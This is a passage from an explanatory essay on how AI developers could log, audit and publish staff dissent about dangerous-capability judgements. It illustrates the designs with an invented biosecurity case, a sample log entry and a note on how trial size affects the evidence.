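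This only helps if the reader understands the objections and can act on them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its plans. An auditor may have more expertise, but could hesitate to criticise a paying client. The auditor could publish how many dissents it had read, and how many it thought the company had failed to answer, to show the public that the system worked.

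The third design is a published summary that attributes each dissent to a team or an outside reviewer. Readers could write to the biosecurity team without knowing that Rao belonged to it. But the team's head would become a gatekeeper, as in the intelligence agencies, and here the head works for the same chief executive as everyone else. The summary could reduce this problem by stating how many team members took each side. Outside reviewers can sign more safely because the company doesn't employ them, but they may still depend on it for access to the next model.

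| Design | Who can check the company's leaders | Protection for staff | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal log | Directors | Only colleagues see the entry | Directors may want the launch too |
| Log open to an auditor or regulator | Someone outside the company | The reader keeps names and details confidential | The reader may lack expertise, power or independence |
| Published summary | Anyone | Teams replace names, and sensitive details stay out | Critics can quote it selectively, and colleagues may guess who objected |

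A developer could publish shortened entries on dissent and keep the full entries in a log that an auditor can read. The auditor could then tell whether the developer had published only the mild dissents.

### A sample entry

This is how Rao and Lindholm's dissent might look in the full log. The case is invented, as before.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim disputed | "The model has not reached the level." The group has agreed that "substantial help" means raising the share of amateurs who succeed by at least 20 percentage points. |
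| Alternative judgement and probability | Rao and Lindholm think the model has reached the level, and put the probability at 60%. The other eight put it at 5%. |
| Reasons | In the trial that Rao and Lindholm watched, amateurs recovered from mistakes when the model told them what had gone wrong. The written tests that the eight relied on don't measure this. |
| Deciding evidence | A trial with 200 amateurs and a harmless organism, in which half use the model and half use only a search engine. If the model's group does better by 20 points or more, the eight will raise their estimate above 50%. If the gap is below 10 points, Rao and Lindholm will lower theirs below 15%. |
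| Response | The eight have read the report of the first trial and keep their estimate. Five of its 14 participants had worked in a laboratory before, so they may already have had the practice that most amateurs lack. The chief executive accepts the majority's view and will release the model, but will block detailed help with laboratory mistakes until the new trial is finished. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or two weeks after the trial's results if that is earlier. The head of risk assessment must reopen the decision. |

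The definition in the first row would have cleared up part of the original dispute before anyone gave a probability. Once the definition is agreed, the two sides can also say in advance what would change their minds, which makes it harder for either to explain away an unwelcome result.

The size of the trial matters as well. Suppose the true success rates for amateurs are 20% with a search engine and 45% with the model, a gap of 25 percentage points. With 30 people in each group, 95% of trials would measure a gap between about 2 and 48 points, so the result could easily mislead both sides. With 100 in each group, the range narrows to about 12 to 38 points, but roughly one trial in five would still show a gap below 20. A result between 10 and 20 points would commit nobody to anything, so the group would have to decide whether to pay for a larger trial.

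For the public version, the developer could replace the two names with "two of the ten reviewers", leave out how the model helped the amateurs, and say that it had removed a detail for safety reasons. It should keep the probabilities and the review date so that readers would know what to ask about if June 2027 passed without an update.
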